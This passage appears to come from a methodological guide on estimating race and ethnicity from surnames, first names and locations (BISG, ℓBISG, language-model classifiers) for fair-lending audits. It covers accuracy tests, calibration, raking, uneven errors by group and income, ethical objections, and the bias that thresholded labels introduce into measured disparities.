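In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared six language models with BISG on 10,000 Florida voters, a quarter of them from each of four racial groups. Gemini 3 Flash classified 84% correctly and BISG 68%, but Gemini used full names and counties while BISG used only surnames and counties. When Gemini also had only surnames and counties, its accuracy fell to 76%, and four of the six models did worse than BISG. The equal-sized groups also put BISG at a disadvantage, because it relies on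 each group's real share of the population. Six wordings of the question gave accuracies from 76% to 81%.

Outside the United States, accuracy depended on local naming customs. In Lebanon, where the voter roll records religious sect, Gemini correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics. In India, it chose the correct caste category, out of four official ones, for 74% of landowners in Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, and for 57% of village heads in Rajasthan, where fewer do. Dasanaike also compared the models' predictions with national totals. Gemini classified 24.7% of a sample of Ugandan voters as Baganda, the largest ethnic group, which makes up 16.5% of the population in the census.

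In these tests, each model gave a single label per person. An auditor cannot use these labels in the weighted estimator, which requires the probability that each label is right.

### Replacing the surname table with lists

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) also uses language models, but it produces probabilities. It replaces the surname table with a short list of typical names for each group (the ℓ stands for "list"). The auditor needs the lists, a file of names and addresses, and each group's share of the population in each place, but not the number of people in each group with a given surname.

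The test on US voters used lists of common surnames from Gemini 3.0 Flash, keeping the 1,000 that the model returned most often for each group. A neural network was then trained to predict from a surname's embedding whether the surname was on each list. Every surname in the voter file was embedded, so each one gets a score for every group, even if it is on no list.

The scores are not probabilities of belonging to a group. Lee is on the Asian list and gets a high Asian score, yet most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. So ℓBISG uses the scores only to sort similar surnames into clusters, and works out from geography which groups the clusters belong to. For cluster *b*, place *g* and group *r*,

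P(*b* | *g*) = Σ P(*b* | *r*) × P(*r* | *g*).

The auditor can calculate P(*b* | *g*), the share of people in a place whose surname is in the cluster, and knows P(*r* | *g*), each group's share of the people there. The auditor doesn't know P(*b* | *r*), the share of each group with a surname in the cluster.

Suppose everyone in two towns is either Maronite or Druze. The first town is 80% Maronite and the second 30%. Surnames from one cluster belong to 17% of people in the first town and 9.5% in the second. If *m* and *d* are the shares of Maronites and Druze with these surnames, then

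0.8*m* + 0.2*d* = 0.17 and 0.3*m* + 0.7*d* = 0.095.

The only solution is *m* = 20% and *d* = 5%. Bayes' rule then gives someone with such a surname a 94% probability of being Maronite in the first town (0.8 × 0.20 ÷ 0.17) and 63% in the second. When there are more places than groups, ℓBISG finds the best fit by regression.

The method fails if the groups' shares do not vary enough between places. It also assumes that each cluster is equally common among a group's members everywhere, which is less demanding than BISG's assumption about individual surnames. If Hispanic residents of one county are mostly of Mexican origin and those of another mostly Cuban, their surnames will differ, but the assumption still holds if each cluster is as common among the Mexican-origin residents as among the Cuban-origin ones.

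Chasalow and colleagues measured how well the probabilities rank members of a group above other people, using average precision, a score for which 1 is perfect. In Florida, ℓBISG nearly matched standard BISG for white voters (0.90 against 0.92) and Hispanic voters (0.80 against 0.81). It was worse for Black voters (0.69 against 0.74) and much worse for Asian voters (0.26 against 0.45), whose list was poor. ℓBISG is therefore mainly useful for unlisted names when a surname table exists. Using it only for those names raised the score for Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames from 0.73 to 0.84 in Florida and from 0.44 to 0.65 in North Carolina. But log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, got slightly worse in both states.

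The method's main advantage is that it works for groups without a surname table. Published tables from the 1900 US census give the number of Asian residents in each county but do not separate Chinese from Japanese people. ℓBISG can estimate the split from lists of Chinese and Japanese surnames. If 5% of a county's residents have a surname on the Chinese list, and the list covers half of all Chinese people, then about 10% of the county is Chinese, assuming nobody else has those surnames. The method estimates each list's coverage by making the Chinese and Japanese estimates add up as closely as possible to the known Asian totals.

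Chasalow and colleagues tested this on all 75.8 million records of the 1900 census, which show who was Chinese or Japanese. Average precision was 0.52 for Chinese people and 0.72 for Japanese people, almost the same as when they gave ℓBISG the true county figures. They got these results even though 81% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were not Asian, since Chinese surnames such as Law and Hay are also English or Scottish. But the highest probabilities were too high, since only 73% of the people given about a 97% probability of being Japanese were Japanese.

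In Lebanon, the researchers estimated the religious sect of 3.7 million voters. Average precision ranged from 0.55 for Roman Catholics to 0.98 for Shia Muslims. Among voters given about a 98% probability of being Armenian Orthodox, only 75% were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because surnames indicated Armenian origin but not denomination. Lebanon has had no census since 1932, so the researchers took each sect's local share from the same voter roll they used to check the results, which made the test easier than a real application would be.

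### Which outputs can serve as weights

An auditor could skip the lists and ask a language model for the probability of each group. Chasalow and colleagues did this with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and combined its answers with local racial shares. This method identified Asian voters in Florida much better than ℓBISG did, with an average precision of 0.43 against 0.26. For Black voters in Florida, the two methods had about the same average precision, but the language model's probabilities were twice as far from the actual frequencies. When the researchers used the probabilities to estimate what share of Black voters in each Florida county were registered Democrats, the typical error was 7.5 points with the language model and 4.4 with ℓBISG. For Asian voters, the language model gave the smaller error, 3.7 points against 4.9.

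| Tool | Groups | Output | Use as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname or full-name embedding | Six US census groups | Probabilities | Yes, with a check if many surnames are unlisted |
| ℓBISG | Any with name lists and some local population data | Probabilities | Yes, but high values for small groups may be too high |
| NamePrism | 39 nationality groups or six US census groups | Probabilities | Only with group shares that fit the audited population |
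| NameBERT | 99 countries | Probabilities of working in a country | Not for ancestry or ethnicity |
| Language model asked for probabilities | Any | Probabilities | Only after checking them against known cases |
| Language model asked for a group | Any | One label | No |
| Distinctive-surname list | Usually one | On the list or not | No |

### Audits outside the United States

Some auditors outside the United States have used birthplace records instead of guessing from names. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from their parents. After concerns about bias, DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on the origins of grant recipients in five separate years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains that the office supplied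 only totals for groups of students. The office counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. Birthplace measures family origin more directly than a surname does, but group totals limit how far an auditor can adjust for differences between individual students.

Fabris and colleagues audited Italian car insurance by entering about 2,000 invented driver profiles on a price-comparison website and collecting quotes from nine companies, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes. They varied the driver's birthplace and gender, along with details such as age, city, car and claims history. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), which updates the audit, reports that the quotes depended on birthplace and gender despite rules against discrimination. Because the auditors chose each birthplace themselves, they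 had no classification errors to correct. But the test measures only the direct effect of birthplace. If immigrants pay more because they live in cities where insurance is expensive, comparing two drivers in the same city will not reveal it.

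## How accurate the probabilities are, and for whom they fail

Researchers test proxies against records in which people reported their own race. In the United States, these are mostly mortgage applications and the voter files of a few states, mainly in the South.

Voter files and mortgage files are both incomplete benchmarks. Chasalow and colleagues excluded 9% of North Carolina's 7.2 million voters and 3% of Florida's 15 million from the 2026 voter files because their race was not recorded. If voters who skip the question differ from the rest of their group, the test will not detect that difference. Voter files also omit noncitizens, who borrow money too. Mortgage files cover borrowers, but people who apply for mortgages may differ from those who apply for car loans and credit cards, the products for which auditors need a proxy.

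### Four measures of accuracy

The table below defines four common measures and shows the results for Hispanic applicants in the CFPB's 2014 test of BISG, which covered 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. An applicant is labeled Hispanic if the proxy probability is at least 80%.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share found | Of the people who report belonging to the group, the share who get its label | 65% |
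| Share right | Of the people who get the label, the share who report belonging to the group | 87% |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC, "area under the curve") | The chance that a random member of the group has a higher probability than a random nonmember; 50% is guessing | 94% |
| Calibration | Whether probabilities match frequencies | Of the applicants given 50–60%, 47% were Hispanic |

A proxy can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every Hispanic probability in the file would leave the AUC unchanged, because the applicants would stay in the same order, but would halve the estimated number of Hispanic applicants. An auditor who uses the probabilities as weights therefore needs good calibration as well as a high AUC.

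### The 2014 mortgage test

The next table gives the results for all six groups, again with an 80% cutoff. The results cover only people whose surnames are in the census table, because the CFPB dropped the others.

| Reported group | Applicants | Share found | Share right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Black | 11,871 | 39% | 89% | 95% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 65% | 87% | 94% |
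| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 73% | 85% | 97% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 0% | 0 of 3 | 68% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 0.4% | 1 of 6 | 68% |

BISG usually gave Black applicants a higher probability of being Black than it gave other applicants, but an 80% threshold identified only 39% of them. Many had surnames that are also common among white people, which kept their probabilities below 80%.

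BISG's Hispanic probabilities were too extreme at both ends. Among applicants given less than a 10% probability of being Hispanic, BISG predicted 1,129 Hispanic people, but there were 1,677. Among those given more than 90%, it predicted 6,312, but there were 5,883.

The method hardly worked for the two smallest groups. All five applicants whose estimated probability of being American Indian or Alaska Native was above 90% had reported being white. None of the 45 applicants whose estimated probability of being multiracial was above 60% had reported that they were.

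Overall accuracy hides such failures. An auditor who labeled every applicant in this file white would be right 83% of the time. Assuming that nobody was Native American would be wrong for only 0.1% of applicants, but they would be all the Native Americans in the file.

The same problem affects tools that use only names. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles and compared their answers with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6% of people overall but for 43% of Chinese women. The race tools' errors were also very uneven, even within groups. Black scholars who had a parent with a PhD were more likely to be labeled correctly than those whose parents had not attended college, while the pattern was reversed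 among Indian scholars.

### Shared surnames and integrated neighborhoods

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, asked whether BISG's mistakes follow a pattern. They gave each voter in the 2018 Florida and North Carolina voter files the most probable race, and about 15% of the labels were wrong in each state. In Florida the method mislabeled 7% of white voters, 15% of Hispanic voters, 34% of Black voters and 48% of Asian voters.

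For Black voters, the error rate rose steeply with neighborhood income. It was about 50% in tracts with a median income between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly 100% in the richest tracts. The rate for Hispanic voters also rose with income, but less. White voters had the highest error rate in the poorest tracts.

Argyle and Barber attribute the pattern to surnames that racial groups share. For people called Brown or Johnson, BISG has to rely mostly on the address, so it tends to be wrong about those whose race differs from that of most of their neighbors. This is often true of Black people in rich tracts and white people in some poor ones.

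Some of these errors would occur even with perfect probabilities. The Jackson in the mostly white tract described earlier had a 29% probability of being Black. If that is correct, 29 of every 100 such Jacksons are Black, and the highest-probability rule labels all 29 white. Other errors come from inaccurate probabilities. Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG overestimates the white share in wealthy tracts and underestimates minority shares at every income level.

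### Errors that change from state to state

A proxy that works in one state may fail in another. Decter-Frain (2022), in *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, tested BISG on about 26 million voters in California, Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. When BISG used surnames and census blocks, its AUC for Asian voters was 93% in California but 78% in Florida. Its estimates of the Black share of the average tract were 4.1 percentage points too low in Georgia and 1.8 points too high in California, so applying a correction based on Georgia's error to California would make the estimates there worse.

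Decter-Frain also trained statistical models on three states at a time and tested them in the fourth. With first and middle names added, these models ranked voters better than BISG in all four states. For example, the AUC for Asian voters in Florida was 81% with BISG and 92% or more with the models. The models also estimated the racial makeup of tracts better than BISG in Georgia and North Carolina, but the results were mixed in the other two states. They were badly calibrated for Asian voters in California, probably because they were trained on states with far fewer Asian residents.

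Out-of-date or unsuitable census tables cause some of these regional errors, but not all. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, built BISG's tables from Florida's own voter file and tested it on the same voters. Since the tables were exact, any error had to come from the assumption that surname and place are independent given race. The statewide totals were close, with the number of Hispanic voters only 1.9% too high. But BISG underestimated that number in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. Overestimates in the remaining counties more than offset these underestimates.

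### Marriage and name change

When a woman takes her husband's surname, BISG uses a name that reflects his ancestry instead of hers. This does little harm if they are of the same race, but otherwise the surname is evidence for the wrong group.

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike 2026) compared BIFSG's accuracy for men and women among more than 38 million voters in six Southern states, using the 2020 name tables. BIFSG correctly labeled 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. The gap was about one point for white voters, and BIFSG was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men. These results may overstate the accuracy an auditor would get, because the study used the racial makeup of each block's registered voters, which an auditor in most states could not obtain.

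Dasanaike used North Carolina's old voter files to find the earlier surnames of women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same surname. When BIFSG used the earlier surname instead of the current one, the share it labeled correctly rose from 11% to 51% for Hispanic women and from 14% to 40% for Asian women. In the six states, 13% of Asian women and 6% of Hispanic women have the surname of a partner of another race.

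An auditor can sometimes recover a woman's earlier surname from her middle name. Among women who share their partner's surname, 42% in North Carolina have a middle name that looks like a surname, but only 15% in Florida do. Ignoring every married woman's surname is a poor alternative because it discards good evidence about the many women whose husbands are of the same race.

In Lebanon, marriage can make a woman's location misleading rather than her surname, because she keeps her surname but the state registers her in her husband's home district. Dasanaike found that ℓBISG correctly identified the sect of 89% of women registered under their own sect, but 29% of those registered under another. Using names alone raised accuracy for the second group to 52%.

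### Native American and multiracial people, and census errors

Native Americans are hard to identify because few of their surnames are distinctive. In the CFPB's test, the AUC for this group was 59% with the surname alone, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which datasets built by other methods gave the wrong race for over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

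Multiracial people usually have one parent's surname, which is weak evidence of the other parent's race or ethnicity. They may also choose different categories on different forms. In Georgia, 11% of the voters in Decter-Frain's data were in the "other" category. BISG underestimated that category by 8.5 points in the average tract and overestimated the white share by 8.6 points, so much of its apparent error about white voters may come from a mismatch between the state's categories and the census's.

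Census errors probably matter less than these problems, at least in areas as large as a tract. If the census missed 5% of a group everywhere, P(*g* | *r*) would not change, because the group's local and national counts would fall by the same proportion. P(*r* | *s*) would fall a little, and someone with a true probability of 50% would get 48.7%. An undercount concentrated in a few neighborhoods would cause larger errors there. The privacy noise described earlier mainly affects auditors who use single blocks.

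### Repairing calibration by raking

People's estimated probabilities of being Black can add up to a total that is known to be too high. Raking, a standard statistical procedure, corrects such errors by adjusting a table until its totals match known ones. Greengard and Gelman apply it to BISG, using the state's voter file for the number of voters with each surname in each county and a Census Bureau survey for each race's share of the state's voters.

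For example, a state might have 200 voters, all Black or white. One county has 100 voters called Jackson, and BISG gives each a 60% probability of being Black. Another has 100 called Miller, each with a 20% probability. The probabilities add up to 80 Black voters and 120 white voters, but the true totals, according to the survey, are 60 and 140.

The auditor first multiplies every Black probability by 60 ÷ 80 and every white probability by 140 ÷ 120. This corrects the racial totals, but each Jackson's probabilities now add up to 92% and each Miller's to 108%. So the auditor rescales each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, which makes the racial totals wrong again, but by less. Repeating the two steps brings the racial totals to 60 and 140 and each person's probabilities to 100%.

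| Stage | Each Jackson's probability of being Black | Each Miller's probability of being Black | Estimated Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 60.0% | 20.0% | 80.0 |
| After one round | 49.1% | 13.8% | 62.9 |
| After two rounds | 47.4% | 13.0% | 60.4 |
| Final result | 47.1% | 12.9% | 60.0 |

In general, the predicted number of voters with surname *s*, place *g* and race *r* is

*m*(*s*, *g*, *r*) = *N*(*g*, *r*) × *N*(*s*, *r*) × *n*(*s*, *g*) × *k*(*r*) × *k*(*s*, *g*),

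where each *N* is a count from the BISG tables, *n*(*s*, *g*) is the number of voters with that surname in that place, and the two *k* terms are the scaling factors that raking finds.

For Florida in 2020, raking reduced the average error in county-level estimates of each group's size from 10% to 4%, and for North Carolina from 7% to 3%. It also improved calibration, which Greengard and Gelman measured by the largest total miscalibration over any range of probabilities. For Black voters, this measure fell from 0.018 to 0.003 in Florida and from 0.031 to 0.005 in North Carolina.

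Raking hardly changed the accuracy of predictions for particular surnames in particular counties. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the average error went from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and from 0.382 to 0.383 in North Carolina. This is because, for people with the same surname and place, the only new term in the formula that differs by race is *k*(*r*), and each race has a single *k*(*r*) for the whole state. Raking can therefore correct Black or Asian probabilities that are too high statewide, but it cannot account for the Asian residents of one county being mostly Korean and those of another mostly Indian.

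The test conditions also favored raking because, for these results, Greengard and Gelman sampled voters to match the survey's racial makeup, which guaranteed that the totals were right. In the full North Carolina file, 2.9% of voters were Hispanic, compared with 5.2% in the survey. Like the adjustment for group shares described earlier, raking depends on knowing the racial makeup of the people in the audit.

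Where some people's race is on file, an auditor can use their records to train a model that corrects BISG's errors. Argyle and Barber trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on Florida voters. Its inputs were BISG's probabilities, each voter's age, sex and party, and the income of the neighborhood. When they tested it in North Carolina, the share of Black voters mislabeled fell from 34% to 27%, while the share of white voters mislabeled rose from 7% to 8%.

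A newer tool can look accurate because it leaves many people unlabeled. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models and older software on 19,998 North Carolina voters. Anthropic's Haiku model labeled only half of the voters and was right about 89% of those, so it correctly identified 45% of the whole sample. An older program, pyethnicity, correctly identified 78.5%. Haiku's 89% came from which voters it labeled, and an audit limited to those voters could give a misleading disparity.

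### The objection that guessing race misrecognizes people

Some critics object to inferring race from names at all. Lockhart and colleagues argue that the practice conflicts with respect for persons, a basic principle of research ethics. People care how others classify them, and governments and scientists have long used imposed racial categories to control populations. The harm is also uneven, because the tools misclassify some groups much more often than others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) raises similar concerns about research on language technology.

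More data would not remove the errors. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a program that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about 23% of them. Similarly, a program that assigns one race to everyone with a surname like Jackson will mislabel some of them, because people of different races share the name.

The usual reply is that BISG was meant for estimating group totals and averages, and that the weighted estimator doesn't assign anyone a single race. Lockhart and colleagues partly agree. They say name-based estimates work better for aggregates than for individuals, and that researchers who want aggregates should use the probabilities instead of labels. They also accept inference for studying how others perceive someone's race, which could apply to a loan officer who reacts to an applicant's name. But they want researchers to refuse to use the method when they can't justify it.

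The reply is convincing for an audit that reports only group averages. It fails if a company uses the same probabilities to decide which customers receive compensation, because mistakes then affect individual customers. Even a group average is accurate only if the errors in the probabilities are unrelated to the outcome.

### When the errors are related to the outcome

Often they are related. In Dasanaike's data, 35% of Asian women with a white partner were registered Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner (counting only women registered with one of the two main parties). BIFSG often takes the former for white, so its estimates for Asian women rest too heavily on the others. He shows that married surnames shift a weighted average for the women of a group by

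[*m*(1 − *m*)(*a*ₒ − *a*ₘ) ÷ (*m* *a*ₘ + (1 − *m*) *a*ₒ)] × δ.

Here *m* is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race, *a*ₘ is their average probability of belonging to their own group, and *a*ₒ is the average for the group's other women. The difference δ is the average outcome of the other women minus that of the women with such surnames.

Suppose *m* is 13%, *a*ₘ is 20% and *a*ₒ is 70%. If a lender approves 80% of the Asian women with misleading surnames and 70% of the others, the true approval rate for Asian women is 71.3%. The weighted estimate is 70.4%, which is 0.9 percentage points too low. If the lender approved both groups at the same rate, the misleading surnames would cause no error in the average.

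Errors that are correlated with income can do more damage. According to Argyle and Barber, North Carolina voters who reported being Black lived in tracts with a median income of $48,435, while those whom BISG labeled Black lived in tracts with a median of $41,193. The method also put Black turnout in the 2016 election at 39%, when it was 59%. Argyle and Barber cite a 2014 study of car lending, written by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane for the American Financial Services Association, which found that BISG performs worse for Black and Hispanic people as their incomes and credit scores rise. Lenders use both to decide whom to approve, so these errors are related to the outcome that a lending audit measures.

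## The thresholded estimator, which gives each person one group

Giving every applicant a group label makes an audit easy to run, because the auditor only has to calculate each group's approval rate and subtract one from another. But labeling people by their neighborhood or surname can also separate them by income, and the measured disparity then includes the effect of income as well as race.

### The rule and the people it drops

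The auditor first chooses a cutoff, *q*, of at least 50%, so that nobody can qualify for two groups. Write P(*u* | *Z*) for the proxy probability that a person belongs to group *u*, where *Z* is whatever the auditor knows about them, such as surname and address. The rule gives a person the label

- *a* if P(*a* | *Z*) is greater than *q*,
- *b* if P(*b* | *Z*) is greater than *q*,
- no label otherwise.

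The estimated approval rate of group *u* is the number of approved people labeled *u*, divided by the number of people labeled *u*.

With two groups and a cutoff of 80%, the rule drops everyone whose probability of belonging to *a* is between 20% and 80%. These people tend to have surnames that several groups share, or to live in mixed neighborhoods, so they are not a random sample of the file.

The highest-probability rule drops no one. With two groups, it gives the same labels as a 50% cutoff, except for ties, but with more groups the labels can differ. Someone with probabilities of 40% Black, 35% white and 25% Hispanic is labeled Black under the highest-probability rule but gets no label with a 50% cutoff.

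Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, list both rules among the methods they have seen most often in fair-lending work. They point out that either rule gives the right answer in large samples only if the people it assigns to a group have the same average outcome as the group's actual members. If the averages differ, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the sample grows.

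### Three loan tables

Two invented examples from Chen and colleagues, called Table A and Table B here, show how the rule can go wrong. Table C adds a third case. Each table has 100 loan applicants in a rich neighborhood and 100 in a poor one. Group *a* has 70 applicants in the rich neighborhood and 30 in the poor one, and the rest are from group *b*.

The auditor knows only where people live, so everyone in the rich neighborhood has a 70% probability of belonging to *a*. With any cutoff from 50% to just under 70%, the rule labels everyone in the rich neighborhood *a* and everyone in the poor neighborhood *b*. With a higher cutoff, it drops all 200 people.

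In Table A, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one.

| Table A | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighborhood | 70 people, 100% approved | 30 people, 100% approved |
| Poor neighborhood | 30 people, 0% approved | 70 people, 0% approved |

The true approval rates are 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, a disparity of 40 percentage points. The thresholded estimator gives 100% and 0%, a disparity of 100 points, because it counts the 30 approved members of *b* as members of *a* and the 30 refused members of *a* as members of *b*.

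In Table A, race makes no difference to approval within either neighborhood. The error comes entirely from a between-place difference, which is a difference in outcomes between people of the same group who live in places with different group shares. Table B also has a within-place difference, which is a difference in outcomes between groups living in the same place. The lender approves members of *b* more often than their neighbors from *a*, though it still favors the rich neighborhood.

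| Table B | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighborhood | 70 people, 70% approved | 30 people, 80% approved |
| Poor neighborhood | 30 people, 20% approved | 70 people, 30% approved |

The true rates are 55% and 45%, a disparity of 10 points, but the thresholded rates are 73% and 27%, a disparity of 46 points. The mislabeled people now make the error worse, because the members of *b* whom the rule counts as *a* have a higher approval rate than the members of *a* it labels correctly.

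Table C reverses the within-place difference, so that members of *a* do better than their neighbors from *b*.

| Table C | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighborhood | 70 people, 80% approved | 30 people, 70% approved |
| Poor neighborhood | 30 people, 30% approved | 70 people, 20% approved |

In Table C, the true rates are 65% and 35%, a disparity of 30 points, while the thresholded rates are 77% and 23%, a disparity of 54 points. The rule therefore overstates the disparity by 24 points, compared with 36 in Table B. In both tables, members of each group do 50 points better in the rich neighborhood than in the poor one, but in Table C the difference between groups within each neighborhood partly offsets the error.

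### The bias formula

Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the error in each group's estimated approval rate. It uses two differences:

- Δ1 compares people who have the label *u*. It is the approval rate of those who don't belong to *u*, minus the rate of those who do.
- Δ2 compares members of *u*. It is the approval rate of those without the label *u*, minus the rate of those with it.

When the auditor uses only location, Δ1 reflects within-place differences and Δ2 reflects between-place differences. In large samples, the error in the estimated rate for group *u* is

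bias = Δ1·C1 − Δ2·C2 + (Δ1 − Δ2)·C3.

The weights depend on how often the labels are wrong. Let *missed* be the share of the group's members who do not get its label, and let *wrong* be the share of the people with the label who do not belong to the group. Then

- C1 = (1 − *missed*) × *wrong*,
- C2 = (1 − *wrong*) × *missed*,
- C3 = *missed* × *wrong*.

For group *a* in Table A, both shares are 0.3, so C1 and C2 are 0.21 and C3 is 0.09. Everyone in the rich neighborhood gets a loan, so Δ1 is 0. Members of *a* without the label live in the poor neighborhood and never get a loan, so Δ2 is 0 − 1 = −1. The bias is 0 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, which is the difference between the estimate of 100% and the true rate of 70%.

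The formula becomes easier to read when its terms are regrouped. C1 and C3 add up to *wrong*, and C2 and C3 add up to *missed*, so

bias = Δ1 × *wrong* − Δ2 × *missed*.

The estimate of a group's average can be biased because people mislabeled as members differ from correctly labeled members, or because the members the rule misses differ from those it finds. The two effects add up to a bias for group *a* of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18 in Table B and −0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 in Table C. In each table, the estimate for group *b* is too low by as much as the estimate for group *a* is too high, so the error in the disparity is twice that amount.

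The formula also shows when labels make a disparity look too small. Suppose a lender approves 80% of *a* and 60% of *b* in both neighborhoods, a disparity of 20 points. Δ2 is zero, so the only error comes from wrong labels, which mix the two groups. The estimated rates are 74% and 66%, a disparity of 8 points.

A derivation in *ℓBISG* gives the same result for labels that depend on surnames within a single place, assuming that a person's name has no relation to the outcome once race and place are known. The disparity measured with highest-probability labels is then the true disparity multiplied by one minus the sum of the two groups' shares of wrong labels, so the labels cannot exaggerate a disparity within a place. If 30% of each group's labels are wrong, a 20-point disparity shrinks to 20 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 8 points.

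### What a higher cutoff changes

Raising the cutoff makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves more of each group without a label. So *wrong* falls and *missed* rises, and the between-place difference gets more weight in the formula. Chen and colleagues prove that this difference has the larger weight whenever the rule labels fewer people than the group contains, which is usually the case with a high cutoff.

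In their car-finance study, Baines and Courchane showed how quickly the weights change in real data by applying BISG to about 292,000 mortgage applications with reported race and counting the errors at two cutoffs.

| Reported group | Missed, 50% cutoff | Wrong, 50% cutoff | Missed, 80% cutoff | Wrong, 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 44% | 76% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 28% | 18% | 41% | 13% |
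| Asian | 40% | 21% | 50% | 14% |
| White | 7% | 9% | 22% | 6% |

For Black applicants, the two weights are nearly equal with a 50% cutoff, but with an 80% cutoff the weight on *missed* is more than three times the weight on *wrong*.

The missed applicants differ from the others in where they live. In tracts where fewer than 10% of residents were Black, the 80% cutoff missed 98% of the Black applicants. The estimated Black approval rate is therefore based almost entirely on people in tracts with larger Black populations. If lenders approve a smaller share of applications there, for instance because incomes are lower, the estimate will be too low for Black applicants as a whole.

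### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested the thresholded estimator on the public HMDA data for 2011 and 2012. They kept about 17 million applications with a known location, reported race and decision, and compared the lenders' approvals with their refusals.

The public records contain no surnames, so the proxy used location alone. It gave every applicant the racial shares of adults in their census tract in 2010. One tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% white, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. With a cutoff of 50% or 80%, the rule labels every applicant from that tract white, including Black applicants, while a 90% cutoff drops everyone from the tract.

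The researchers tried all three cutoffs. The estimates were about right for white applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so the rule overstated both the Black-white and the Hispanic-white gap. The overstatement grew with the cutoff. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% with a 50% cutoff to 63% with a 90% cutoff. (The weighted estimator erred in the opposite direction on the same records.)

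The formula explains the pattern. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group exceeded the cutoff had lower approval rates than those elsewhere, which pushed the estimated approval rates for both groups down. Within most tracts, white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbors, as in Table C, which pushed the estimates up. The difference between tracts had the stronger effect, and that effect grew as the cutoff rose.

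For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, by contrast, the rule could overstate or understate the gap with white applicants. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Asian Americans more often live in mixed neighborhoods, and their average income and credit standing are closer to those of white Americans. Location-only labels also identify very few Asian applicants. In Baines and Courchane's data, a tract-based rule identified only 3.6% of Asian applicants with a 50% cutoff and 10 of 9,662 with an 80% cutoff. An average based on so few people, all from unusual tracts, can be wrong in either direction.

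Chen and colleagues think the same mechanism explains most or all of the overestimates that others reported with BISG, since BISG also uses location. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and adding surnames weakens the link between a person's label and their neighborhood. With a 50% cutoff, BISG identified 72% of the Hispanic applicants in Baines and Courchane's data, while the tract alone identified 22%. For Black applicants, the figures were 48% and 25%. Their explanation is therefore probably stronger for Black applicants, whose labels still depend heavily on where they live.

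### Why a low cutoff is not safer

The lowest cutoff produced the smallest errors in the mortgage test. Chen and colleagues explain that a lower cutoff did better because two errors of opposite sign came closer to canceling out. These errors may not cancel in another lender's file, so the test result is a poor reason to choose the lowest cutoff.

Suppose a lender's approval rate is 8 percentage points higher for Black applicants whom BISG misses than for those it finds, so Δ2 is 8 points. Δ1 is the gap in approval rates between people wrongly labeled Black and Black applicants correctly labeled as such. The next table uses the error shares for Black applicants from the table above to show the error in the estimated Black approval rate for three invented values of Δ1. For simplicity, each example uses the same Δ1 and Δ2 at both cutoffs.

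| Δ1 | Error with 50% cutoff | Error with 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −3.3 points | −5.6 points |
| 10 points | +0.2 points | −3.8 points |
| 20 points | +4.6 points | −1.6 points |

When Δ1 is 10 points, the 50% cutoff looks almost perfect. When Δ1 is 20 points, the same cutoff makes Black applicants appear to do much better than they did, and the 80% cutoff is more accurate. An auditor cannot tell which row applies without knowing people's race.

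Lowering the cutoff sometimes has no effect. Chen and colleagues simulated three neighborhoods with 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 people, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of residents belonged to the advantaged group. Cutoffs of 75% and 50% both drop the 4,000 people in the evenly mixed neighborhood, because nobody there has a probability above 50% of belonging to either group. When approval depended only on income, and income only on neighborhood, the thresholded estimator overstated the disparity more as income had a larger effect on approval.

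### Overestimates before 2019, and a recent underestimate

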